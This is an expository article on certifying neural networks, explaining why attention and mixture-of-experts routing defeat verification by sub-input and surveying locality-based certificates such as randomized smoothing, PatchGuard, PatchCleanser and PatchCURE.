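# How input-dependent routing undermines divide-and-conquer verification of learned systems

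## What it means to verify a network in parts

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove what a trained network will do on every input in some set. Testing only shows what the network does on the inputs someone tried. The field exists largely because researchers discovered that an attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering a correctly classified picture too slightly for a person to notice. A classifier can have this weakness even if it is highly accurate on ordinary test pictures.

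Proofs of this kind require a lot of computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a retrospective on ten years of networks designed for certification, notes that exact verification is NP-complete for common feedforward networks, and the time it takes can increase sharply as the network grows. One response is to divide and conquer, using a decomposition that replaces one intractable problem with many small ones whose answers together settle it.

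A network is easiest to verify in parts when its design fixes in advance which inputs can affect which outputs. Most large language models are not designed this way. They use attention, a layer in which each position in the text takes a weighted average over other positions, with weights computed from the text. Many also use a mixture of experts, a layer in which a small router selects a few of several subnetworks, called experts, for each token (a word or a fragment of one). Both are forms of input-dependent routing, meaning that the input determines which information or parameters the network uses. So even if a part of the input passes a check alone, the network might handle it differently when other parts are present. How much this undermines verification depends on what is divided and what counts as a pass.

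### Certificates and what they cover

A certificate is a proof, or a claim with a stated probability of error, that a model's output has some property for every input in a given set. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a property that does not hold. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, because a verifier that declines every request is sound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which always report whether a harmful change to the input exists, from conservative methods, which either certify that there is none or decline, and may decline even when there is none.

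The property that most of this literature tries to certify is local robustness. Fix an input $x$ and a small distance $\epsilon$. The network $f$ is locally robust at $x$ if every input within that distance gets the same label, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) writes as

$$\|x_0 - x\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x_0) = \arg\max f(x).$$

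For images, the distance usually measures how much the pixel values change. For text, *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens that differ. In both cases the property concerns only stability, so a network can satisfy it while consistently giving the wrong answer.

Randomized smoothing gets a certificate by changing the model. Start with any classifier $f$, add random Gaussian noise to the input many times, and let the majority of $f$'s answers decide. The result is a new, smoothed classifier $g$. If $f$ returns the winning class with probability at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other class with probability at most $p_B$, then Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

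$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius comes to about 0.64. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a real network, so one estimates them by sampling, and the certificate carries a small stated chance of being wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the method certified correct answers within radius 0.5 for 49% of test pictures, at a time when no other certified defence had worked there at all.

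For a routed model, the smoothing certificate covers $g$ but not $f$ run once on a clean input. The theorem makes no assumption about the internal structure of $f$, so it covers any function from inputs to labels, including a network that chooses its experts based on the input. Wang and colleagues argue that existing certifiers, including smoothing, presuppose a fixed computation graph, which a mixture of experts doesn't have. For Gaussian smoothing, this claim seems to conflict with the theorem.

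### Three ways to divide the work

The first way to divide the work is by parts of the input, called sub-inputs, such as a patch of a picture, a passage of a document, or a single token. The verifier or tester examines each sub-input with the rest removed or held at a neutral value, then tries to conclude something about complete inputs.

A second way is to divide the system by component. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, apply a technique from software called assume-guarantee reasoning. One proves that a component has the desired property under an assumption about its inputs, then proves that the rest of the system meets that assumption. In their example, a car must stop for red lights. One proof covers the brakes and the vehicle, and shows that the car stops within three seconds if the perception network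 outputs "red". Another shows that the network labels certain sets of images correctly. Together, they show that the car stops for a red light whenever the camera image falls in one of those sets. They say it is hard to find an assumption that is strong enough to prove the first component's property but weak enough for the rest of the system to meet.

The third way to divide verification is by region of the input space. Each check runs the whole network on complete inputs, but only on those in a small neighbourhood. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe doing this for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that takes in quantities such as the distance and angle of an intruding aircraft. They clustered inputs with known labels and used a solver to try to prove that the label stays constant throughout the region around each cluster. The solver proved this for 125 regions and ruled out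 particular wrong labels for another 52. Each region's proof is independent of the others, so the proofs can run in parallel.

Routing threatens these three kinds of division to very different degrees. If a collection of regions covers the set of interest and each region passes, the whole set passes, whatever the network contains. Routing can make a region slower to check, but it can't make the combination invalid. (Păsăreanu and colleagues' regions don't cover everything, so their guarantee applies only to inputs that land in one.) Division by component is also safe in principle, because the rule for combining the proofs is logically valid for any components whose assumptions have been proved. Division by sub-input has no such rule. Checking one patch with the rest of the picture greyed out gives a result only for pictures whose other patches are grey. Extending that result to normal pictures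 requires knowing how the other patches can change what this patch does. Input-dependent routing causes problems at this step, so the case against divide-and-conquer verification mainly concerns division by sub-input.

### What depends on the whole input

The standard form of attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Each position $i$ holds a vector, from which fixed matrices compute a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. With $d_k$ for the length of the query and key vectors, the output at position $i$ is

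$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

The middle step is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. In the first layer, the value $v_j$ depends only on position $j$, and the score $s_{ij}$ only on positions $i$ and $j$. The weight $a_{ij}$ depends on every position, because the scores for all positions appear in its denominator. If position $i$ gives two tokens a score of 0 each, each gets a weight of one half. Add a third token with a score of 2.08, and since $e^{2.08}$ is about 8, the weights become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The first two tokens' weights have dropped by a factor of five, although the tokens and their scores haven't changed. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives this coupling as the reason transformers remain harder to verify than feedforward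 networks.

From the second layer on, each position's vector is already a mixture of other positions, so the values and scores also depend on every position. Text generators usually block attention to later positions, in which case the values and scores depend only on the current and earlier positions. A convolution, the standard layer of older image networks, slides one small filter with fixed weights across the input. One attention layer connects all pairs of positions, whereas a single convolutional layer does not if its filter is narrower than the input, as Vaswani and colleagues point out.

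Expert selection works on one token at a time. Let $h$ be the token's vector when it reaches the layer. In the form that *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives for current models, with softmax scores,

$$w = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r h), \qquad S = \mathrm{TopK}(w, k), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}\, E_i(h).$$

The router matrix $W_r$ scores all the experts, the $k$ highest-scoring experts form the set $S$, and the layer returns a weighted average of their outputs. Some models use a sigmoid instead of the softmax, or skip the rescaling. Only $W_r$ and the parameters inside the experts $E_i$ stay fixed across inputs. Since $h$ has normally passed through attention, it contains information from the whole text, which therefore affects the scores, the selected set and the experts' outputs.

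The top-k step also introduces jumps. With $k = 1$ and two leading scores of 2.00 and 1.99 before the softmax, raising the second by 0.02 sends the token to a different expert, and the output jumps by however much the two experts' outputs differ. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), who brought these layers to large language models, wrote in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* of "theoretically scary discontinuities" but added that they hadn't seen them cause trouble in practice. They were interested in training the network well, and the discontinuities are a greater concern for someone who wants a proof about every input near a given one.

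In some designs, even the complete input doesn't determine which experts are selected. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "expert choice" routing, where each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, so the experts that process a token depend on the other tokens competing for them. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), experts have limited capacity, and tokens from all the images in a batch compete for it. The output for one image can then depend on which other images are in its batch. For such a model, the definition of local robustness above isn't well formed until the rest of the batch is fixed.

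### A gate, two experts and 100 inputs

A toy classifier shows how checks of sub-inputs go wrong. Its input has two parts, A and B, each an integer from 0 to 9. A gate sends B to expert 1 if A is 7 or less, and to expert 2 if A is 8 or 9. Expert 1 handles every value of B correctly, but expert 2 fails only on B = 7.

A tester who knows none of this picks 0 as the neutral value for both parts. The tester tries all ten values of A with B at 0, then all ten values of B with A at 0. All 20 checks pass, 19 of them distinct because (0, 0) comes up twice. They reach expert 2 only with B = 0 and B = 7 only with expert 1, so they miss the failures at (8, 7) and (9, 7), two of the 100 joint inputs. Repeating the same checks would never find them. The testing still looks thorough, because it covers every value of each part and runs both experts.

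The same number of checks, 20, can find the fault if the tester opens the network and feeds each expert all ten values of B directly, because expert 2 fails on 7. Ten runs of the gate, one for each value of A, confirm that it can select expert 2. Together, these 30 small checks cover all 100 joint inputs. This method, division by component, works on this routed model because the tester has access to its internals and the gate ignores B. A router deep in a language model receives a vector that attention has already mixed, so it would usually have some information about B as well.

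When testers cannot inspect a system's internals, the standard software engineering approach is to test combinations of input values. An input with six parts, each with ten possible values, has a million combinations, so testers don't try them all. Combinatorial interaction testing instead covers every combination of values for any two parts, or any three. *TestifAI* (2026) states the assumption behind this method, that most failures need only a few factors to coincide. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) supports this assumption for ordinary software, reporting that a limited number of interactions among components cause nearly all failures. Pairwise testing would catch the fault in the toy classifier. If the gate selected expert 2 only when two separate parts both had special values, pairwise testing could miss the fault,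 and testers would need to cover triples. The attention formula allows a failure to depend on any number of positions, up to the length of the text, because every position enters the denominator. Whether trained models actually fail because so many values coincide is an empirical question.

### When separate checks are enough

Now replace the gate by a sum. A neural additive model, in the notation of Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, computes

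$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

where each $f_i$ is a small network that sees a single feature. Say the model answers "yes" when the score is at least zero, and the current input scores 5. Ten checks show that changing A can lower the score by at most 2, and ten more that changing B can lower it by at most 1.5. Then no joint change can lower it by more than 3.5. Twenty checks have certified all 100 joint inputs.

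If A and B could each lower the score by 3, each would pass its own check with 2 to spare, but together they would take the score to −1. So even for a sum, it isn't enough that each part passes separately. Separate checks suffice if each one also establishes how much of the margin its part can use up. For continuous features, these amounts must be proven, because sampling can miss a dip in a feature's curve deep enough to change the prediction, as Bassan and colleagues show with an example. They have a verifier bound each $f_i$ separately and in parallel, then use the bounds to find the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. That search can take exponentially many verifier calls on a general network, but only a logarithmic number on an additive one after the parallel step.

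Much of that advantage disappears once features interact. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow each term of the sum to read several features at once. They prove that finding the smallest such set is then as hard, in the worst case, as it is for general networks, even when each term reads at most a constant number of features. Checking one given set still takes a single verification query. None of their terms involves a router, so interaction alone can make the search this hard.

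Refaeli and colleagues also show that checking terms separately can remain sound, but may fail to certify a correct answer. In their example, three binary features feed two terms, one reading features 1 and 2 and the other reading 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 are fixed and feature 2 is free. If feature 2 is 0, the terms contribute −2 and 3; if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the positive answer is safe. A verifier that handles the terms separately must give each its own copy of feature 2, so it adds the two worst cases, gets −4, and does not certify the answer. Separate checks can therefore miss a real failure, as the tester with the neutral values did by never letting the parts vary together, or fail to rule out an impossible one, as this verifier did by letting the parts vary more freely than they can.

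Verifiers for attention mostly accept the second kind of error. Many first compute a separate interval for each score $s_{ij}$ and then look for the worst softmax output over all combinations of scores in those intervals. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi solve that problem exactly, and prove that no sound method can get a better lower bound from separate intervals alone. But separate intervals ignore the fact that a single change to the input moves several scores together, along with the values. The effect of this omission varies. On a small attention model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, their method, which uses separate intervals, certified 77.8% of correctly classified test images at a pixel change of 0.03, compared with 20.3% for a standard verifier. With all ten digits, it certified 1.2%, though some of the uncertified images may really have been vulnerable.

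### Routing is one cause among several

An ordinary dense network can do everything the gate did. Let $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1 and take

$$f(a, b) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1),$$

where ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in neural networks, replaces negative numbers by zero. With 0 as the neutral value, changing either part alone leaves the output at 1. Changing both gives −1. There is no attention here and no router, only one unit with fixed weights. Any claim that routing is the reason why checks of sub-inputs fail has to reckon with this.

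Trained dense networks also seem to contain something like routing. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) trained substitutes for the middle dense layer of each of three small language models, the largest with 410 million parameters. Mixtures of experts imitated the layer better than dense substitutes with the same number of active neurons. This advantage vanished on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real text activations, so it comes from other structure in those activations. The substitutes fit well only on average, which isn't enough to certify a network, but the result suggests that removing the explicit router wouldn't remove the routing.

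The presence of attention doesn't settle whether a network can be decomposed, either. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tried to split classifiers into smaller components for different classes, then tested whether the reassembled model agreed with the original near its decision boundaries, where small changes to the input flip the label. Language transformers mostly passed, while vision models, including convolutional networks as well as vision transformers, often failed. If attention were the deciding factor, the language models should have done worst. However, the study divided networks by component and tested them on sampled inputs, so its results bear only indirectly on sub-inputs.

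Routing makes it impossible to read the connections off the architecture. In a convolutional network, an engineer can work out from the filter widths, before running any input, which pixels can reach a given feature (its receptive field). A fully connected layer connects everything to everything, but each connection has a fixed weight that the engineer can look up. ReLU units switch on and off with the input, but the weights behind them don't change. An attention weight $a_{ij}$ has no value until there is an input, because the stored parameters are only the matrices used to compute it. It may be 0.001 on one text and 0.8 on the next.

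Expert routing also allows many possible connections. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B selects 4 of 60 experts for each token in each of its 24 layers, so each selection can be any of 487,635 sets. Newer models have more experts to choose from. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 routed experts for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. Most of the possible sets may never occur, but we can't tell which from the architecture. When Wang and colleagues perturbed the input texts of Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the set of experts changed for more than half of the tokens.

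## Certificates that rely on fixed locality

A verifier can prove some guarantees about a network using little more than its receptive fields. If an attacker can change only one corner of an image, every feature whose receptive field lies outside that corner keeps its exact value, so the proof only has to cover the other features.

### The receptive-field lemma

Let $f_n$ be an output or an internal feature, and let $R_n$ be a set of input positions. Then $R_n$ is a valid receptive field for $f_n$ over a set of allowed inputs if, for any two allowed inputs $x$ and $x'$,

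$$x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \in R_n \;\Rightarrow\; f_n(x) = f_n(x').$$

With this definition, it is immediate that an output cannot change if nothing in its receptive field changes. The hard part is finding a set that is small and still meets the definition. For a network with fixed connections, one can build it layer by layer. Suppose feature $i$ of layer $\ell$ depends directly on a fixed set $N_\ell(i)$ of features in the layer below. Start with $R_0(i) = \{i\}$ for the inputs themselves, and take

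$$R_\ell(i) = \bigcup_{j \in N_\ell(i)} R_{\ell-1}(j).$$

The lemma follows by induction on the layers. If two inputs agree on $R_\ell(i)$, they also agree on $R_{\ell-1}(j)$ for every $j$ in $N_\ell(i)$. If the lemma holds for the layer below, every feature that $i$ depends on has the same value for both inputs, and so does $i$. The lemma holds trivially for layer 0, so it holds for every layer. For example, two stacked convolutions with filters three pixels wide have a receptive field five pixels wide.

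The condition must hold for every pair of allowed inputs, which is easy to get wrong. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's receptive field as the pixels for which its gradient is non-zero. At a single image, this definition can leave out pixels that matter. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ has zero gradient at $a = 0$, yet raising $a$ to 2 changes its value from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect the paper's certificates, because they take the field sizes from the architecture. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) defines the receptive field more strictly, as the union of all positions that can matter for some allowed input.

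### Attention inside a fixed window

The proof works for any function that a layer applies to the features it depends on, even if the function is discontinuous and computes its own weights from those features. The lemma therefore still holds for attention if each position can attend only to a fixed window. The softmax denominator then sums over that window alone, so a change outside it cannot alter that position's weights.

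The same is true of most mixture-of-experts layers. The router scores the experts using the token's vector $h$, so the choice of experts, including any jumps in it, depends only on the receptive field of $h$. The exceptions are designs in which tokens compete for places in an expert. In those designs, a token far outside the window can displace this one, so the receptive field has to include all the competing tokens.

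Windows do grow when layers are stacked. Let each token attend to itself and the $W - 1$ tokens before it. Each layer extends the reach by another $W - 1$ tokens, so after $L$ layers the receptive field has width

$$r = L(W - 1) + 1.$$

With a window of 128 tokens and 12 layers, an output can depend on at most 1,525 tokens. With a window of 4,096 and 32 layers, the limit is 131,041, so the last output for a document of 100,000 tokens can depend on all of it, although no single layer reaches back more than 4,095 tokens. The receptive field of a convolutional network grows with depth in the same way. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, it is 483 pixels wide by the last convolutional layer, while the images the network classifies are usually 224 pixels wide.

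Fixed groups of tokens that don't overlap keep the receptive field from growing with depth. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds such a network from a vision transformer, which divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, each 16 pixels wide. Normally every token attends to every other, but in this variant tokens attend only within their own group, for instance a block of 2 by 2 tokens. No information passes between blocks, so the receptive field stays at 32 by 32 pixels however many of these layers are stacked. One global attention layer, or one summary token that exchanges information with every group, would be enough to connect all the blocks.

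Suppose instead that each position picks the 64 highest-scoring positions in the whole text. On any one input, it averages over only those 64 values. But changing a token anywhere might make it score high enough to be picked, so the receptive field is the whole text. Sparse attention helps with this kind of certificate only if the set of candidate positions does not depend on the input.

### How many features a patch can reach

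The lemma is most useful against adversarial patches. A patch is a small region, such as a sticker on a road sign, in which an attacker can set the pixels to anything. Assume there is one square patch of width $p$, anywhere in the picture. Along one axis, let feature $i$ depend on the $r$ pixels from $is$ to $is + r - 1$, where the stride $s$ is the distance between neighbouring receptive fields. If the patch covers pixels $a$ to $a + p - 1$, it overlaps this field exactly when

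$$a - r + 1 \le is \le a + p - 1.$$

That range contains $p + r - 1$ consecutive whole numbers, of which at most

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

can be multiples of $s$. So the patch can change at most $k$ features along each axis, and at most $k^2$ in total.

PatchGuard applies this bound to BagNet-17, a version of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. BagNet-17 has $r = 17$ and $s = 8$, so a 224-pixel picture yields 26 features along each axis, or 676 in total. A patch 32 pixels wide, which covers about 2% of the picture, can reach $\lceil 48/8 \rceil = 6$ features along each axis, so at most 36 of the 676 can change. For ResNet-50, the same bound allows every feature to change.

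### From a count to a certificate

Limiting the number of corrupted features isn't enough if the network averages them, because one enormous value can outweigh all the rest. Xiang and colleagues saw something like this when they attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the picture. On ImageNet, the attack raised the share of features that would have produced a wrong label on their own from 59.9% to 84.4%, but the network's final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the pictures. A certificate requires replacing the average with something that limits each feature's influence.

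The simplest replacement is a vote in which each feature picks one class and the class with the most votes wins. A patch that reaches $m$ features can move at most $m$ votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than $2m$. With 36 corrupted features, a result of 370 votes to 290 is safe, because the attacker can narrow it only to 334 to 326. Clipping works similarly but keeps more information. An earlier defence, Clipped BagNet, limits every feature's score for every class to the range from −1 to 1. The 36 corrupted features can therefore favour a wrong class by at most 72, and the prediction is safe if the other 640 favour the right one by more than 72.

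Both methods allow for corrupted features scattered all over the picture, when in fact they must lie in one window of 6 by 6 features. PatchGuard's own method, robust masking, takes advantage of this. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the window with the most evidence for that class, deletes it, and adds up what is left. Suppose the true position of the patch is a window $w$. Let $t$ be the evidence for some wrong class outside $w$, which the attacker cannot touch, and $e$ the evidence that the attacker creates inside it. The method deletes the strongest window, whose evidence $e'$ is at least $e$, so the final score is

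$$t + e - e' \le t.$$

However extreme the patch, it cannot raise a wrong class above that class's original score outside the window. In the worst case for the right class, the attacker removes all the evidence inside $w$ and the method then deletes the strongest remaining window. If the right class has 90 points outside $w$ and loses 15 to the deletion, its remaining 75 still exceed a wrong class's 60. The verifier makes this comparison for all 441 positions of the window, using features from a single run of the network. These 441 comparisons cover all $256^{3072}$ possible contents of a 32 by 32 pixel colour patch.

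Here, separate checks of sub-inputs do settle the whole problem, but the network is much less accurate. On ImageNet, PatchGuard was right for 54.6% of unaltered pictures, compared with 76.1% for an undefended ResNet-50, and it certified 26.0% against the 2% patch. Certified accuracy was only 13.3% when the network was trained without deleting windows of features. The method is fast, though. On an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it certified 86.7%, it took 16.6 milliseconds per picture, compared with 11.8 for ResNet-50. Larger receptive fields make the network more accurate but let a patch affect more features. When Xiang and colleagues widened the field from 17 to 33 pixels on the ten-class task, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 95.0% to 96.3%, and certified accuracy fell slightly, to 86.0%.

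One can get a weaker guarantee without giving up the accurate model. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) run a conventional object detector alongside a classifier with small receptive fields that marks where objects seem to be in the picture. If the classifier marks something that the detector has no box for, the system raises an alarm. They prove that, for certified objects, the system either detects at least part of the object or raises the alarm, whatever patch the attacker uses. Adding this defense reduced the detector's normal performance by less than 1%. An attacker may still be able to set off alarms at will, which matters if the system drives a car.

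### Many outputs and one attacker

PatchGuard combines many local features into one answer. Other networks give many answers to one input, such as a label for each node of a graph. In a typical example, the nodes are papers in a citation graph, and the task is to predict each paper's subject from its own words and those of the papers it is linked to. In a graph network with two message-passing layers, each node's label depends only on nodes at most two links away.

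Suppose 100 nodes have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, and separate certificates show that each node's label withstands any four changes within its neighbourhood. If an attacker can make ten changes to the graph, no individual label is certified, because each certificate covers only four. But flipping a label takes at least five changes in its neighbourhood, so the attacker can flip at most two labels, and at least 98 are safe. The guarantee doesn't specify which 98, because the attacker can choose which two to flip.

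Real neighbourhoods overlap, so Schuchardt and colleagues turn this argument into an optimization problem. Let $b_m$ be the number of changes at node $m$, $r$ the attacker's total budget, and $p_n$ the smallest number of changes for which the certificate of node $n$ fails. Let $\psi_m^{(n)}$ be 1 if $m$ lies in the receptive field of $n$, and 0 otherwise. The attacker's best result is then at most

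$$\max_{b,\,t} \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m \psi_m^{(n)} b_m \ge p_n t_n, \quad \sum_m b_m \le r,$$

where $t_n$ is 1 if label $n$ might flip and 0 if it can't. Allowing fractions makes the problem much faster to solve. It can only overestimate the attacker, so the certificate stays sound. On Citeseer, a citation network of 2,110 papers, the average certifiable radius for deleted word features rose from 7.18 to 351.73, and each certificate took 0.29 seconds. The certificates for single nodes were the same as before. All the improvement came from knowing which nodes could affect which labels.

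In graph attention networks, each node computes weights for its neighbours from their features. The method worked on these networks as it did on networks with fixed weights. The lemma implies this result, because the graph determines which nodes can have influence.

A certificate can't rely on fixed locality if the attacker can add links. In a two-layer network, one new link can bring any node into the neighbourhood of any other. The union of all possible receptive fields is then the whole graph, even if each label depends on only a handful of nodes in any one graph. Schuchardt and colleagues write that their notion of locality "breaks down if the receptive fields are data-dependent" and the adversary can extend them arbitrarily. Both conditions are necessary. Deleting links also changes the receptive fields, but can only shrink them, so the original neighbourhoods remain valid and locality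 still improves the certificates. Content-based attention over a whole text is like a graph in which the attacker can add links, while attention inside a fixed window is like one in which the attacker can only weaken or strengthen existing links.

### When distant inputs matter a little

Many networks are only roughly local, meaning that each output can depend on the whole input but depends mostly on a small part of it. The lemma doesn't help here, because even a small influence counts as dependence. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) certifies such networks by using different noise for different outputs.

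Take the task of labelling every pixel in a street scene. Ordinary randomized smoothing adds the same amount of noise everywhere. Much noise gives strong certificates but ruins the labels. In localized smoothing, one divides the picture into a grid and smooths each cell's labels separately, with little noise in and around that cell and more noise further away. If the smoothed network gives a pixel its label with probability $q$, and $\sigma_d$ is the noise level at input position $d$, then the label is safe against any change $\delta$ with

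$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{\sigma_d^2} < \left(\Phi^{-1}(q)\right)^2.$$

With $q = 0.9$, noise of 0.15 nearby and noise of 1 far away, the label withstands a nearby change of size 0.19 or a distant one of size 1.28. An attacker therefore needs separate changes to flip labels in two distant cells, and solving an optimization problem like the one for graphs gives the number of labels that can be flipped within a limited budget.

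Like ordinary smoothing, localized smoothing also covers models with unrestricted attention, and locality only affects how good the result is. For U-Net, a convolutional network for labelling pixels, counting the separately certified labels gave no guarantee beyond a total change of 0.45, while solving the optimization problem extended the limit to 1.15. But each of the 15 grid cells needs its own set of noisy pictures, and Schuchardt and colleagues took 10,240 samples per cell, or 153,600 in total. When they gave ordinary smoothing the same total, it did better over most of the range of settings. On Citeseer, with five clusters of nodes instead of 15 cells, localized smoothing did better even when the totals were equal.

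It also requires guessing in advance which parts of the input matter for which output. Nearby pixels and linked papers are reasonable guesses. Schuchardt and colleagues mention that a transformer's prediction for a token may depend mainly on a few other tokens, which need not be close. If those tokens are in different places in every text, it is hard to see how to choose the noise.

### Hiding parts of the input from an attention model

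A system can be made local even if its network isn't, by restricting the network's input. De-randomized smoothing runs a classifier on many small pieces of a picture, typically narrow vertical bands, and takes a vote. Each band's vote depends only on the pixels in that band, whatever the classifier does with them, so the patch bound applies with $r$ equal to the band's width. Smoothed ViT and several related defences use a vision transformer as the classifier, with attention connecting everything within a band but nothing across bands.

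In PatchCURE's ImageNet comparison, the most robust version of Smoothed ViT certified 38.2% of pictures against the 2% patch, while the same method with a convolutional network certified 14.0%. However, Smoothed ViT was right for 73.2% of unaltered pictures, about ten points fewer than an undefended transformer. Each band shows only a slice of the scene. If telling two classes apart takes both the head and the tail of an animal, and no band contains both, the model can only guess from each band, and adding up the guesses doesn't recover the connection between head and tail.

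PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence, does the opposite and hides a small part of the picture at a time. It uses a set of masks chosen so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. Call this mask $M^*$. The verifier takes an unaltered picture $x$ and checks that the classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$ under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. If so, no patch can change the defended answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, state the theorem and the procedure that it protects:

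1. Classify the picture without a mask, then under each single mask.
2. If some mask gives a different label from the unmasked picture, add each of the other masks to it in turn. If the different label survives all of them, return it.
3. If no such label survives, return the label of the unmasked picture.

Once $M^*$ hides the patch in a patched picture $x'$, $x'$ and $x$ look the same, so the label is $y$ under $M^*$ alone and under $M^*$ combined with any other mask. If the unmasked label is wrong, the label under $M^*$ differs from it and passes the second round, so the system returns $y$. A wrong label can never pass the second round, because adding $M^*$ changes it to $y$. The system therefore also returns $y$ when the unmasked label is already $y$.

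This argument doesn't depend on how $f$ works internally, so the classifier can use global attention or a mixture of experts, provided other pictures in the batch don't affect its answer. The certificate doesn't need a single receptive field. In the example of the gate with two experts, checks of sub-inputs missed the fault because the gate ran on complete inputs that the tester had never tried. When in use, PatchCleanser instead runs the classifier on masked pictures, and in the decisive cases the verifier has already checked those same pictures.

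Masking takes a lot of computation, because 36 masks give 666 single masks and pairs to check. PatchCURE reduces this computation by combining the two approaches. Its first layers use attention in fixed groups, so the patch bound limits how many of their features can change. The system computes these layers once, applies the masks to the features instead of the pixels, and repeats only the remaining layers for each mask. The table gives the results that Xiang and colleagues measured on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the picture.

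| System | Correct on unaltered pictures | Certified | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, undefended | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Smoothed ViT, most robust version | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchCURE, all 12 attention layers in groups | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, 9 of 12 attention layers in groups | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, no attention layers in groups | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
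| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fast version runs about as quickly as the undefended transformer. Its groups are seven vertical strips, each two tokens wide, and a 32-pixel patch can touch two of them. The slow version keeps global attention and loses only about one point of accuracy on unaltered pictures, but its certified accuracy is 61.6%, compared with 82.5% ordinary accuracy. If the label depends on a small detail, or on two details that a pair of masks can hide together, some pair will produce the wrong label and the certificate will fail. The system may still classify the unaltered picture correctly, so ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal these failures.

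### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure for this task since then, a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch, with a single round of masks instead of two. The masks are arranged so that at least $k$ of them cover any possible patch. When the masked predictions disagree, the system returns a class that appears exactly $k$ times, or the majority class if there is none. The paper's theorems prove that the masks provide the required coverage, but they don't prove that this vote recovers the right label, and it seems that the vote can fail.

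Suppose $k = 6$ and the classifier labels a picture correctly under every mask. An attacker then adds a patch. The six masks that cover the patch still give the right label, and so does one other mask, but all the rest give the same wrong label. The right label now appears seven times, so the rule for exactly six doesn't apply, and the defence returns the majority label, which is wrong. The published theorems don't rule out such a patch. Unless someone supplies the missing step, the 75.5% isn't a certified accuracy in the same sense as the other figures, and double masking has the best result of these defences on ImageNet, at about 62%.

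Zhou and colleagues still treated PatchCURE as the state of the art among masking defences in 2026, and certified 53.4% with it in their own tests at this patch size. They designed their own system to certify pictures that may already have a patch on them. Double masking can't do this if the patch fools the classifier, because covering the patch restores the right label, which disagrees with the unmasked answer, and the picture fails the check. Their system uses up to four masks at a time to allow for both the existing patch and another that an attacker might add. It returned a certified correct label for 24.8% of successfully attacked ImageNet pictures, where PatchCURE certified none, but it certified only 39.5% of unaltered pictures. The proof assumes that each input picture is either unaltered or has a single patch of limited size.

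Training on masked pictures can matter more than the choice of defence. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applies PatchCleanser to two convolutional networks that recognize road signs. With normal training, the defence certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of test pictures, because the networks misread partly hidden signs. After training with masks, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. These results come from 2,000 test pictures and one training run per setting. The networks learned to identify a sign from part of it, which is possible because a road sign usually contains more information than is needed to recognize it.

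### Answering from one passage at a time

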